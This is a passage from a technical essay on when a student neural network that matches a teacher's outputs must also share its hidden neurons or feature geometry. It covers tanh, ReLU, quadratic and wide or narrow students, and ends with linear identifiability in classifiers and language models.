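Counting parameters gives the same threshold. The teacher has md weights, but m(m − 1)/2 parameters describe a rotation that doesn't affect the output. Subtracting these from md and dividing by d² leaves κ − κ²/2. For d = 1,000 and m = 500, the teacher has 500,000 weights and the threshold is 375,000 examples. The student needs no data for the other 125,000 or so parameters because they describe the rotation, which it never learns.

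Maillard and colleagues derived the formula with methods from statistical physics, and Barbier and colleagues cite a later rigorous treatment by Xu and colleagues (2025). Maillard and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the best possible error for large networks. In their noiseless experiments, ordinary gradient descent from random weights reached zero training error but had about twice the best possible test error. Averaging the predictions of many runs almost closed this gap, which suggests, though they have not proved it, that each run ends at a more or less random solution among those that fit the data.

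*On the Impact of Overparameterization* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2023) proves that with unlimited data and Gaussian inputs, gradient flow from random initial weights converges to the teacher's matrix WᵀW with probability one, provided the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher. The loss isn't convex, but all its local minima are global. For finite data, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) derives an exact recovery threshold under very weak weight decay and conjectures one for training without weight decay. The derivation replaces the training inputs with a simpler Gaussian model, a step that simulations support. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (Yang, 2026) shows that under certain conditions, a single exact training loss curve determines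 the eigenvalues of the teacher's matrix.

### Cubing the neurons instead

Replace the squares in the first example with cubes. The teacher now computes x1³ + x2³, and the rotated student computes

(0.6x1 + 0.8x2)³ + (−0.8x1 + 0.6x2)³.

On the input (1, 0), the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0.216 − 0.512 = −0.296. Changing the student's readout weights can't make the two networks match, because the terms in x1²x2 and x1x2² would both have to vanish, which happens only if both weights are zero.

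No other pair of neurons gives the teacher's function. For a student with neurons u and v, the matrix of second derivatives of the output is 6(u·x)uuᵀ + 6(v·x)vvᵀ. Its determinant is 36(u·x)(v·x)D², where D is the determinant of the matrix with rows u and v. The teacher's determinant is 36x1x2, so if the functions are equal, (u·x)(v·x) must be a multiple of x1x2. Factorisation into linear factors is unique up to order and scale, so one student neuron points along x1 and the other along x2. The coefficients of x1³ and x2³ then fix both lengths at 1. The same argument works for k linearly independent neurons with k inputs.

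So for the cubic network, equal outputs imply equal neurons, except for their order.

### What the readout can absorb and what the layer can produce

The readout can absorb any rotation of the hidden features, in nonlinear networks as in linear ones. But the student also has to produce the rotated features. If its layer computes σ(W1x), where σ acts on each neuron separately, it needs weights W1′ such that

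σ(W1′x) = Qσ(W1x) for every input x.

In a linear layer, the weights W1′ = QW1 always produce the features rotated by Q. In a nonlinear layer, usually no weights do. For example, take two ReLU neurons, max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), and rotate them by 45 degrees. One of the rotated features is (max(0, x1) + max(0, x2))/√2, which has kinks along two lines. A single ReLU neuron has a kink along only one line, so it can't produce this feature with any choice of weights.

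We can still reorder the neurons in any layer. In a tanh layer, we can also flip a neuron's sign by flipping its incoming weights and bias, because tanh is odd. In a ReLU layer, we can also multiply a neuron's output by a positive number c, since max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). The table lists what typically remains unknown when a student has the teacher's width and matches its outputs on all inputs.

| Neurons | What remains unknown | Teacher's geometry recovered? | Teacher's neurons recovered? |
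|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any invertible linear map | no | no |
| Squared, with equal fixed readout weights | a rotation before the squaring | yes, before the squaring | no |
| Cubed, with equal fixed readout weights | order | yes | yes |
| tanh | order and signs | yes | yes |
| ReLU | order and positive scales | only after fixing the scales | yes |

Reorderings and sign flips count as rotations, so a tanh student has its teacher's geometry as well as its neurons, however either network was trained. A ReLU student may instead resemble student B, with the teacher's neurons at different scales. Weight decay can determine these scales by balancing each neuron's incoming weights (including its bias) against its outgoing ones. The student then has the teacher's geometry if the teacher's neurons are balanced too.

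### Recovering tanh networks from their outputs

Charles Fefferman (1994) proved that a tanh network's function determines its depth, widths, weights and biases, except for the order and signs of its neurons. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, list the conditions that both networks must satisfy:

- Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.
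- Every weight is nonzero.
- If two neurons in a layer of D neurons receive input from the same neuron, the ratio of their two weights is not a fraction with a denominator of 100D² or less.

Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy all three conditions with probability one. But the first condition excludes networks without biases, and the second excludes any network with missing connections.

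The proof extends the network's function to complex inputs. For a network with one real input t and one hidden layer, each neuron contributes a term λ tanh(ωt + θ) to the output. This term becomes infinite at the complex points

t = (−θ + iπ(n + 1/2))/ω, for every integer n.

These points, called poles, lie on a vertical line. The line's position gives θ/ω and the spacing of the poles gives |ω|, so they determine ω and θ up to a common sign. The rate at which the output grows near a pole gives λ/ω, so changing the sign of ω and θ also changes the sign of λ, which is exactly the sign flip that tanh allows.

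If several neurons have poles on the same line, the one with the largest |ω| has the pole nearest to the real axis. No other neuron shares that pole unless it has the same weight and bias up to sign, so one can identify this neuron, subtract its term and repeat. In a deeper network, the next layer applies tanh to a quantity that becomes infinite at each pole, so new poles accumulate around the old one. One can therefore also determine the network's depth from the pattern of poles.

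Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, replaced Fefferman's conditions with two much weaker ones. Every neuron must have a path to the output, and no two neurons can receive the same inputs with the same weights and bias, up to a common sign. Any two tanh networks that meet these conditions and compute the same function are identical except for the order and signs of their neurons. The result also covers networks with missing connections and connections that skip layers. The second condition is necessary because two identical neurons can divide their total outgoing weights between them in any way without changing the network's function.

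### Recovering ReLU networks from their outputs

ReLU networks are harder to recover because some of their neurons may have no effect on the output. For example, a second-layer neuron that computes max(0, −max(0, x)) is zero for every x, so its outgoing weights can have any value without changing the output.

Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions that exclude such cases. They consider two networks with the same architecture and the same outputs on a set Ω of inputs. The weights and biases are then equal, except for the order and positive scales of the neurons, if both networks satisfy four conditions:

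- The weight matrix of each hidden layer has linearly independent rows, so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it.
- Every neuron switches between zero and positive somewhere in the interior of the region that its inputs cover.
- Each such switch affects the output.
- The kinks made by later layers never fill a whole hyperplane within that region.

The proof uses the kinks in the network's function, which occur where neurons switch on. A first-layer neuron's kink lies along a hyperplane, while later neurons' kinks bend where they cross that hyperplane. The last condition ensures that the two kinds of kink are distinguishable. The proof recovers the first layer's weights from the hyperplanes, then moves on to the next layer.

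They also give an example that violates the first condition, with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

f(x) = max(0, 2x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2).

Negating all the first-layer weights leaves f unchanged. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the output changes by the total of the three neurons' weighted sums, which is zero. But the hidden features do change. On the input (0, 1), they are (2, 0, 0) in one network and (0, 1, 1) in the other, with lengths 2 and 1.41. A ReLU student with the same width as its teacher can therefore match the teacher's outputs without matching its neurons or the geometry of its hidden features.

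*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) drops the requirement that layers never get wider. It proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. Random Gaussian weights fall in this set with positive probability, because an open set has positive volume, but that probability may be small.

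They also constructed an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing the network's function, even though removing any neuron would change what the remaining architecture can compute. So checking that a ReLU teacher has no superfluous neurons isn't enough to show that a student can recover it.

Their theorem also shows that the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output has 3,151 parameters and 100 hidden neurons, so its function can vary in 3,051 independent ways. The 100 subtracted parameters correspond to one scale per hidden neuron. In a full-rank linear network, the number subtracted is k² for each hidden layer of k neurons.

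All these theorems require exactly equal outputs, and those for ReLU networks require equality on a region, not just a finite training set. Nearly equal outputs can be much less informative. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that, for the usual activation functions and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there are sequences of networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere, even though any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit. The Gram-matrix lemma has an approximate version with an explicit error bound, but no such general bound exists for the weights of nonlinear networks.

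### How much data it takes for neurons to align

The theorems describe a student that knows the teacher's whole function. Barbier and colleagues study a student with less data. Their teacher has d inputs and a number of hidden neurons proportional to d, and the student sees n examples, where n is proportional to d². The student knows the architecture and uses Bayesian inference, so it considers all possible weights and gives more probability to those that better explain the data.

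They find a threshold, the specialisation transition. Below it, a typical student neuron has almost no overlap with any teacher neuron, and the student learns only combinations of the teacher's weights. Above it, student neurons line up with individual teacher neurons.

We can see why by writing the activation function as a sum of constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher terms. The quadratic part of the teacher's output depends on its weights only through the d × d matrix WᵀAW from earlier, which has about d²/2 distinct entries. The cubic part depends on a d × d × d array with about d³/6 distinct entries. With 200 inputs, these numbers are about 20,000 and 1.3 million. A number of examples proportional to d² is enough to learn about the matrix but not to estimate the array entry by entry. The student can learn the array only by finding the neurons that generate it, and until then the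 cubic and higher terms act as noise.

Below the threshold, the student therefore learns only what it could learn from a quadratic network. Tanh has no quadratic term, so with tanh the student does not learn even this. The test error stays flat as the amount of data increases, then drops suddenly at the transition.

When a purely quadratic teacher has Gaussian weights and groups of equal readout weights, the student never reaches a specialised phase, because no amount of data can distinguish the teacher from its rotations. If every teacher weight is instead 1 or −1 and the student knows this, it can identify single neurons up to order and sign, because a rotation usually turns such weights into other numbers.

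Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a formula for individual neurons when the activation function has no quadratic term. A teacher neuron with readout weight v is recoverable if

(n/d)v² / (Δ + ε) > λσ,

where Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the student's remaining error and λσ is a constant that depends on the activation function. The neurons that the student has not yet learned contribute to ε, so they make the others harder to find. At a given total noise, a neuron with half the readout weight needs four times as many examples.

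The overlap q between the teacher neuron and a student neuron, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is the value that maximises

λg(q) + q + ln(1 − q).

Here λ is the left side of the inequality, and g(q) is the average product of the activation function's values at two standard Gaussian variables with correlation q. For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, g(q) = q³. Near q = 0, the other two terms add up to about −q²/2, which outweighs λq³, so zero is always a local maximum. At λ ≈ 1.46, a second maximum at q ≈ 0.65 becomes higher than the one at zero, so the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65.

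When the teacher's neurons have different readout weights, the student can recover them one after another as the amount of data grows, in order from largest weight to smallest. If the weights fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, recovering twice as many neurons takes about four times as much data.

These results come from heuristic calculations, not proofs. Nguyen and Barbier's simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons agree with the predicted overlaps, but the simulations started with the recoverable neurons already set to the teacher's values. The agreement therefore confirms the predicted properties of the aligned solution, but not the predicted location of the threshold.

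Training may also fail to find the aligned solution even when the data are sufficient. In Barbier and colleagues' experiments with ReLU neurons and equal readout weights, sampling from a random start stayed at the unaligned solution, and Adam reached a similar error. When their algorithms found the aligned solution, the time they took grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The evidence was inconclusive for Gaussian readout weights. Nguyen and Barbier found that Adam's error closely matched the prediction for tanh neurons with unequal readout weights, although about 5% of the weakest neurons remained unlearned even with plentiful data. For a wide nonlinear student, I would therefore not take identifiability as evidence that training has recovered the teacher's neurons.

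### Targets that depend on a few directions

In a multi-index model, the target depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. It has the form f(x) = g(Ux), where U has r orthonormal rows and the link function g can be any function of r numbers. For example, a target with 1,000 inputs might depend on only two weighted sums of them.

If g is unknown, the features Ux are identifiable only up to a rotation, because replacing U by QU and g(z) by g(Qᵀz) gives the same function for any rotation Q. This replacement is possible because the layer that computes Ux is linear and g is unrestricted. If U were not required to have orthonormal rows, the same argument would allow any invertible linear map.

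The subspace spanned by the rows of U is identifiable if f depends on all r directions. The gradient of f at x is Uᵀ∇g(Ux), which always lies in this subspace, and the gradients at different inputs together span it. A comparison of student and teacher should therefore use the two subspaces rather than individual directions.

With only one direction, a rotation is just a sign. Maillard and colleagues summarise the known results for noiseless Gaussian data when g is the square. An estimate better than chance becomes possible at about d/2 examples, and exact recovery at about d. A standard message-passing algorithm needs about 1.13d.

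Whether a basis can be recovered depends on how the link function g is constrained. The neurons of the cubic teacher x1³ + x2³ were identifiable when the student had to be a sum of two cubes. If g can be any function, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) represent the teacher equally well, with g(z1, z2) = (0.6z1 − 0.8z2)³ + (0.8z1 + 0.6z2)³.

A much weaker assumption than knowing g is often enough to recover the basis. Suppose we know only that r = 2 and that the target is a sum g1(z1) + g2(z2) of two unknown smooth functions. If the target is still such a sum after a rotation by an angle φ, its mixed second derivative in the rotated coordinates, sin φ cos φ (g2″(z2) − g1″(z1)), must be zero everywhere. Unless φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, this requires g1″ and g2″ to be the same constant, so the two functions must be quadratic with equal leading coefficients, or both linear. For every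 other pair of functions, the outputs determine the two directions up to order and sign.

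## What happens when the student has the wrong width or cannot represent the teacher?

The recovery theorems for tanh and ReLU networks assume that the student has the teacher's width and reproduces its outputs exactly. People rarely know the right width, and they often choose a network that is too wide because it trains more reliably. Such a student can fit the teacher exactly and still have different hidden geometry. A student that is too narrow, or of the wrong kind, cannot fit the teacher at all, and we can conclude much less about its features.

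### What the extra neurons do

Suppose a teacher with two hidden neurons computes 3σ(x1) + σ(x2), where σ is its activation function. A student with six hidden neurons can match it exactly:

| Student neuron | Outgoing weight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x1) | 2 | copy of the teacher's first neuron |
| σ(x1) | 1 | another copy of the first neuron |
| σ(x2) | 1 | copy of the teacher's second neuron |
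| σ(x1 + x2) | 5 | cancels with the next neuron |
| σ(x1 + x2) | −5 | cancels with the previous neuron |
| σ(7x1) | 0 | no effect |

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and a smooth σ that has no symmetry around zero. It proves that if the student's outputs match the teacher's on all inputs, every teacher neuron must appear in the student at least once, and the outgoing weights of its copies must add up to the teacher neuron's outgoing weights. The student's other neurons must belong to groups with equal incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero.

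A student with the teacher's width r has r! isolated solutions, one for each order of the neurons. Adding one neuron per layer joins these into a single connected set. One path between them turns the spare neuron into a copy of a teacher neuron, then shifts the outgoing weight from the original neuron to the copy. The original neuron then has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can change freely. The hidden features change continuously along this path while the output stays the same.

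*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) extends the classification to neurons with biases and to the usual activation functions. A neuron with a bias but zero incoming weights adds a constant, which the next layer's biases can cancel. In tanh networks, some copies may have the opposite sign.

### Why duplicates change the geometry

Suppose the teacher's features are (h1, h2) and the student's are (h1, h1, h2), with the outgoing weight of h1 split between the two copies. For inputs x and y, the entries of the two Gram matrices are:

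- teacher: h1(x)h1(y) + h2(x)h2(y)
- student: 2h1(x)h1(y) + h2(x)h2(y).

Duplicating h1 gives the student the geometry of (√2h1, h2), which stretches one axis, as in student B of the running example. No isometry can undo this stretch, even when combined with a uniform rescaling. If h1 and h2 are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the two networks is 0.95. With ten copies of h1, it falls to 0.77. Groups of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel can distort the geometry further, since their incoming weights are arbitrary.

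The teacher's features are still a linear function of the student's, because we can keep one copy of each teacher neuron and ignore the rest. The geometry is also preserved up to scale if the student copies every neuron equally often, because this multiplies the whole Gram matrix by a single number. The set-up used by Mele and colleagues forces equal copying, because all the readout weights are fixed and equal. Their ten-neuron student needs five copies of each teacher neuron to fit a two-neuron teacher exactly. In their simulations, training moved students towards such groups of copies.

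In ReLU networks, the effect of duplicating a neuron depends on how the copies' weights are scaled. If two equal copies keep the original incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones, the neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix doubles. If they halve the incoming weights and keep the outgoing ones, its contribution halves. Dividing both the incoming and outgoing weights by √2 leaves the Gram matrix unchanged and, if the original neuron was balanced, keeps the sum of squared weights at its minimum. Weight decay can therefore preserve the geometry of a balanced ReLU teacher in a wider student.

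Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, describe every student that fits the teacher exactly when all ReLU readout weights equal 1 and the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal. Each student neuron is either zero or a positive multiple of one teacher neuron, and the multiples for each teacher neuron sum to 1. If n student neurons are multiples of the same teacher neuron, their combined contribution to the Gram matrix is between 1/n and 1 times that teacher neuron's contribution.

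Weight decay can favour duplicate neurons in tanh networks, where rescaling the incoming weights changes the function. If a neuron has incoming weights of length w and outgoing weight a, replacing it with n equal copies, each with outgoing weight a/n, gives a sum of squared weights of nw² + a²/n, which is smallest when n is near |a|/w. For a = 3w, the sum is 10w² with one neuron and 6w² with three copies. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights then has three copies of this neuron, and its geometry differs from the teacher's if other neurons have fewer copies.

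In quadratic networks with every readout weight fixed at one over the network's width, the student's weighted sums before squaring still match the teacher's up to an isometry and a common scale, however wide the student is. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, find that training selects the member of the continuous family of exact fits that is closest to the initial weights. They also find that extra neurons speed up learning only modestly.

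### ReLU neurons that match no teacher neuron

A ReLU student can also differ from the teacher by replacing neurons with their mirror images, if the resulting linear terms cancel or other neurons supply them, as in the three-neuron example in the previous section. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) use this construction in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* to show that a ReLU student with zero loss can contain neurons whose direction matches no teacher neuron's.

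In that example, not even a linear map turns the student's features into the teacher's. Each teacher neuron, max(0, z), has a kink along one line, and the only student neuron with a kink there is its mirror image, max(0, −z), which no scaling can make equal to max(0, z).

If negative readout weights are allowed, a wide enough student can do this for any ReLU teacher. For example, this five-neuron student computes max(0, x1):

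max(0, −x1) + ½max(0, x1 + x2) − ½max(0, −x1 − x2) + ½max(0, x1 − x2) − ½max(0, x2 − x1).

The last four terms add up to x1. None of the five neurons points in the teacher neuron's direction, and four of them don't lie along the same line as the teacher neuron.

Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by using the absolute value |z| as the activation function and allowing only non-negative readout weights. When the loss is zero, every student neuron must lie along the same line as a teacher neuron. This is because each neuron adds an upward kink to the output. Upward kinks can't cancel, so each student kink must coincide with a teacher kink. Reversing a neuron's direction doesn't change its output because |−z| = |z|.

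### When each teacher neuron must have a counterpart

Tian proves that, under certain conditions, every teacher neuron in a two-layer ReLU network has a student counterpart along the same line, possibly its mirror image. The student must be at least as wide as the teacher, but the inputs need not be Gaussian. In the simplest version of the theorem, the training inputs fill an open region around the origin and:

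- no two teacher neurons lie along the same line
- every teacher neuron's kink passes through the region
- the student's gradient is zero on every example
- for each teacher neuron, some student neuron is active on part of its kink, and the two neurons' outgoing weight vectors are not orthogonal.

The proof uses the gradient of that active student neuron. Where the neuron is active, its gradient is a weighted sum of the outputs of all teacher and student neurons, and must be zero. ReLU functions with different kinks are linearly independent, so only a student neuron with the same kink can cancel the teacher neuron's contribution. The same argument shows that student neurons without a teacher counterpart contribute nothing to the output, provided that enough other student neurons are active on their kinks.

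With finite data, the theorem gives approximate alignment. For error ε, d inputs and K neurons in the two networks combined, the number of examples needed grows as K^(5/2)d²/ε, and training must include slightly shifted copies of each example. The gradient on every example must be below αε/(5K^(3/2)√d), where α is the inner product of the two outgoing weight vectors. For K = 30, d = 100 and α = 1, this bound is about ε/8,200. Neurons with large outgoing weights can meet the bound while the gradient is still fairly large, which explains why students in Tian's experiments matched them first.

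For deeper networks, Tian proves alignment only for the lowest layer, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with depth. In experiments with four-layer networks, students had counterparts of teacher neurons in every layer, but the match was best in the lowest one. The theorem also assumes the student's gradient is already tiny on every example, so it doesn't show that training will make it that small.

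### Recovering the teacher from several wide students

If several wide students contain the teacher's neurons, comparing them can separate those neurons from the redundant ones. Martinelli and colleagues use this idea in their Expand-and-Cluster method:

1. Train students of increasing width until one reaches nearly zero loss.
2. Train several students of that width from different starting weights, using the teacher's outputs as targets.
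3. Cluster the incoming weight vectors of all the students' first-layer neurons. Keep only large, tightly aligned clusters, since copies of teacher neurons recur across students while redundant neurons vary. Replace each cluster with the neuron from the student with the lowest loss.
4. If there are more hidden layers, feed the reconstructed layer's outputs to new students and repeat.
5. Fine-tune the complete network.

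For activation functions such as ReLU, the method also fits a linear correction after step 3, because the signs of the neurons may be wrong.

They tested the method on 150 small teachers designed to be hard to learn. For one teacher with four hidden neurons, none of 20 students with four neurons reached zero loss, but the method recovered the teacher exactly from students at least twice as wide. With students four times as wide as their teachers, it recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, or 79%. The recovered networks had the right number of neurons in 111 of these cases and at most four extra in the others.

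The method also worked on small image classifiers when the students were trained on the teacher's numerical outputs and not just its chosen class. The reconstructed neurons pointed in nearly the same directions as the teacher's. Most reconstructed layers were between 0% and 28% too wide, but the layer for a ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR10 was 92% too wide. Images of clothing were enough to recover a network trained on handwritten digits, so the inputs did not have to come from the teacher's training data. The method is still impractical for larger networks because training the students to such a low loss takes too much computation.

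### Narrower students: copy or average?

A student narrower than its teacher could copy some of the teacher's neurons and ignore the rest, or use each of its own neurons to approximate several of the teacher's. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) study this choice in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* for a teacher of k neurons and a student of n < k neurons. They assume Gaussian inputs, no biases and the S-shaped activation function erf. The teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal, and its readout weights all equal 1.

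A single student neuron fits all k teacher neurons best when it points along their average. Its incoming weights then have length 1/√(2k − 1), its outgoing weight is k, and the mean squared error is

L(k) = (2/π)(k arcsin(1/2) − k² arcsin(1/(2k))).

For wider students with n neurons, still fewer than the teacher's k, Şimşek and colleagues consider solutions in which each student neuron either copies one teacher neuron or averages a separate group of them. They prove that the gradient is zero at all such solutions. The best one copies n − 1 teacher neurons and uses the last student neuron to average the remaining k − n + 1.

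With eight teacher neurons and four student neurons, the best solution of this kind has three student neurons that each copy one teacher neuron and a fourth that averages the other five. Its error is L(5) ≈ 0.072, compared with 4L(2) ≈ 0.093 if each student neuron averages two teacher neurons. Since the variance of the teacher's output is 8/3, the student accounts for about 97% of it, even though it has separate neurons for only three of the teacher's eight. A student can therefore have a small output error and still lose much of the teacher's hidden representation. Two students can also reach the same error with different features, because there are 56 ways to choose which three neurons are copied.

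In simulations, students narrower than about 0.46k always converged to the solution in which n − 1 neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last averages the rest. Students wider than about 0.6k always converged to a solution in which each neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron. Between these widths, either could happen. The approximate copies gave a lower error only above about 0.75k, so students between 0.6k and 0.75k consistently ended at the worse of the two solutions. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the first solution is the best possible for sufficiently narrow students.

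### Teachers outside the student's class

A student that can't represent its teacher may learn none of the teacher's features. Suppose x1 is a standard Gaussian variable and x2 = x1² − 1 + noise, where the noise is independent of x1 and has variance 2. The teacher computes x1² − 1. A linear student can't compute this, and x1 doesn't improve its fit because x1 and x1² − 1 are uncorrelated. Its best fit is x2/2, which explains half the variance of the teacher's output. If the student's weights are balanced, its hidden features depend only on x2, which the teacher doesn't use. Adding hidden neurons doesn't help, since the student remains linear.

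Such students can still agree with one another. The balance argument for linear networks uses only the map the student computes, so all balanced students that learn x2/2 have the same features up to an isometry. We therefore can't infer from their agreement whether they could represent the teacher.

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the coefficients of the best linear fit equal the average gradient of the teacher's output (Stein's lemma). They therefore lie in the subspace spanned by the directions that affect the teacher's output, so the student can't depend on an input that the teacher doesn't depend on. The average gradient can still be zero, as it is for x1² − 1, and then a linear student learns nothing.

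Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and Gaussian inputs. The result concerns local minima, which are points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. If the student's readout weights are non-negative at such a point, every student neuron that affects the output has its weight vector in the span of the teacher's weight vectors. This holds for any student width, even if the student can't fit the teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues also cite a proof by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2023) that SGD with weight decay moves first-layer weights towards the relevant subspace for Gaussian multi-index targets.

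### When the right width isn't enough

A student with the right architecture can still get stuck at a local minimum with positive loss. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) classifies such minima for two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, orthonormal teacher weights and all readout weights equal to 1. It groups them by how many student neurons point roughly opposite to a teacher neuron. The other neurons change direction and length to offset the error this causes, until turning a reversed neuron slightly no longer lowers the loss.

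The table gives the percentage of gradient flow runs that ended in each family when the teacher had 17 hidden neurons. It covers three student widths, with 10,000 random starts at each.

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
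| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

At the teacher's width, about 87% of runs failed to find the teacher's function, even though the student could represent it. Adding one neuron makes the minima with a single reversed neuron unstable, but some with two or more reversed neurons remain minima. In a separate comparison of training methods, gradient descent reached the exact fit in 77.5% of runs with 19 neurons, or 99.5% when the readout weights were also trained. Extra width makes an exact fit more likely, but it also allows duplicate neurons, which change the geometry of the hidden features.

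Zhou and colleagues prove that for their absolute-value networks, gradient descent reaches zero loss once the loss falls below a threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on the student's width, but in their proof it shrinks as r^(−162) for r teacher neurons, which makes it too small to guarantee success in practice.

Widening the student does not always remove bad local minima. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a ReLU teacher with two inputs and three neurons, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For this teacher, a local minimum with positive loss exists at every student width of three or more. A wider student can represent the same minimum by splitting one neuron into several with the same direction. The construction does not establish how often training ends in such a minimum.

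They also show that a learned linear skip connection, which adds a trainable weighted sum of the inputs directly to the output, can remove these minima. Suppose the teacher's readout weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in a plane. If the student has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative readout weights is an exact fit. This works because max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, so the skip connection can fit the linear part while the rest of the student fits a network of absolute values. They conjecture that the result also holds when the weight vectors don't lie in a plane.

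However, the skip connection also makes the neurons' signs unidentifiable. A student can fit the teacher max(0, x1) exactly with the hidden neuron max(0, −x1) and a skip connection that adds x1, but its hidden feature is then zero wherever the teacher's is positive. So although the skip connection removes the bad minima, an exact fit no longer guarantees that the student has the teacher's hidden geometry.

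### The strongest provable match

| Student's width | Can the student represent the teacher? | Result of training | Strongest match proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | yes | exact fit | tanh: a rotation, since the neurons match up to order and sign; ReLU: neurons up to order and positive scale, under the previous section's conditions |
| Wider | yes | exact fit | smooth asymmetric activations: at least one copy of every teacher neuron; ReLU: a counterpart along each teacher neuron's line, under Tian's conditions; quadratic: an isometry and a common scale, before squaring |
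| Same or wider | yes | local minimum with positive loss | ReLU with Gaussian inputs and non-negative readout weights: weight vectors in the teacher's span |
| Narrower | no | local minimum | the same result for ReLU; no match for the whole hidden layer |
| Any | no, wrong kind of network | best fit | no match with the teacher in general; balanced linear students still match one another up to an isometry |

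## What is fixed inside classifiers and language models that give the same predictions?

The recovery theorems for tanh and ReLU networks depend on the exact form of every layer. A different kind of theorem, for classifiers and language models, depends only on how the readout turns the last hidden layer into probabilities, not on how the network computes that layer.

Let x be an input and y a possible output. In a classifier y is a class label, and in a language model it is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network computes a vector f(x) of m hidden features, and its readout holds a vector g(y) of the same length for every possible output. The predicted probabilities satisfy

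log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* shows that this family includes ordinary deep classifiers, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the masked-word model BERT, and some self-supervised image models.

### Equal predictions leave an invertible linear map

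Suppose a teacher (f, g) and a student (f′, g′), both with m features, give every output the same probability on every input. Pick a reference output y0. Subtracting its log-probability from that of another output y removes Z(x), so

(g(y) − g(y0))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y0))·f′(x).

Now pick m more outputs y1, …, ym. Let L be the m × m matrix with columns g(yi) − g(y0), and let L′ be the student's version. The m equations together are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L and L′ are invertible, then

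f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so a single invertible linear map connects the two networks' features on every input. This result is called linear identifiability. It holds even if the two networks have different depths or architectures, because the proof does not depend on f's internal structure.

The assumption that L and L′ are invertible is called the diversity condition, and it requires at least m + 1 outputs for m features. Language models usually have more than enough outputs. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 features and about 50,000 tokens. Image classifiers often have too few, because a classifier with ten classes and 512 features has only nine independent differences between output vectors. Its predictions therefore determine at most nine weighted sums of the features and leave the other 503 dimensions undetermined.

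### When the linear map is a rotation

The map A is a rotation when AᵀA = I. From the formula for A,

AᵀA = L(L′ᵀL′)⁻¹Lᵀ,

and this equals I exactly when L′ᵀL′ = LᵀL. These two matrices are the Gram matrices of the differences between output vectors. The features therefore match up to a rotation exactly when the output vectors are the same distances apart in both networks.

The running example fails this test when we turn it into a classifier with three classes, a, b and c, whose logits are 0, 4x1 and x2. On the input (0.5, 1), all three networks below give these classes probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%.

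| Network | f(x) | g(a), g(b), g(c) | Distances a–b, a–c, b–c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (2x1, x2) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 1, 2.24 |
| Student A | (−x2, 2x1) | (0, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 0) | 2, 1, 2.24 |
| Student B | (4x1, x2) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 |

Student B satisfies the diversity condition and makes exactly the same predictions as the teacher, but its features have a different geometry. The freedom found in linear networks therefore remains when the outputs are probabilities.

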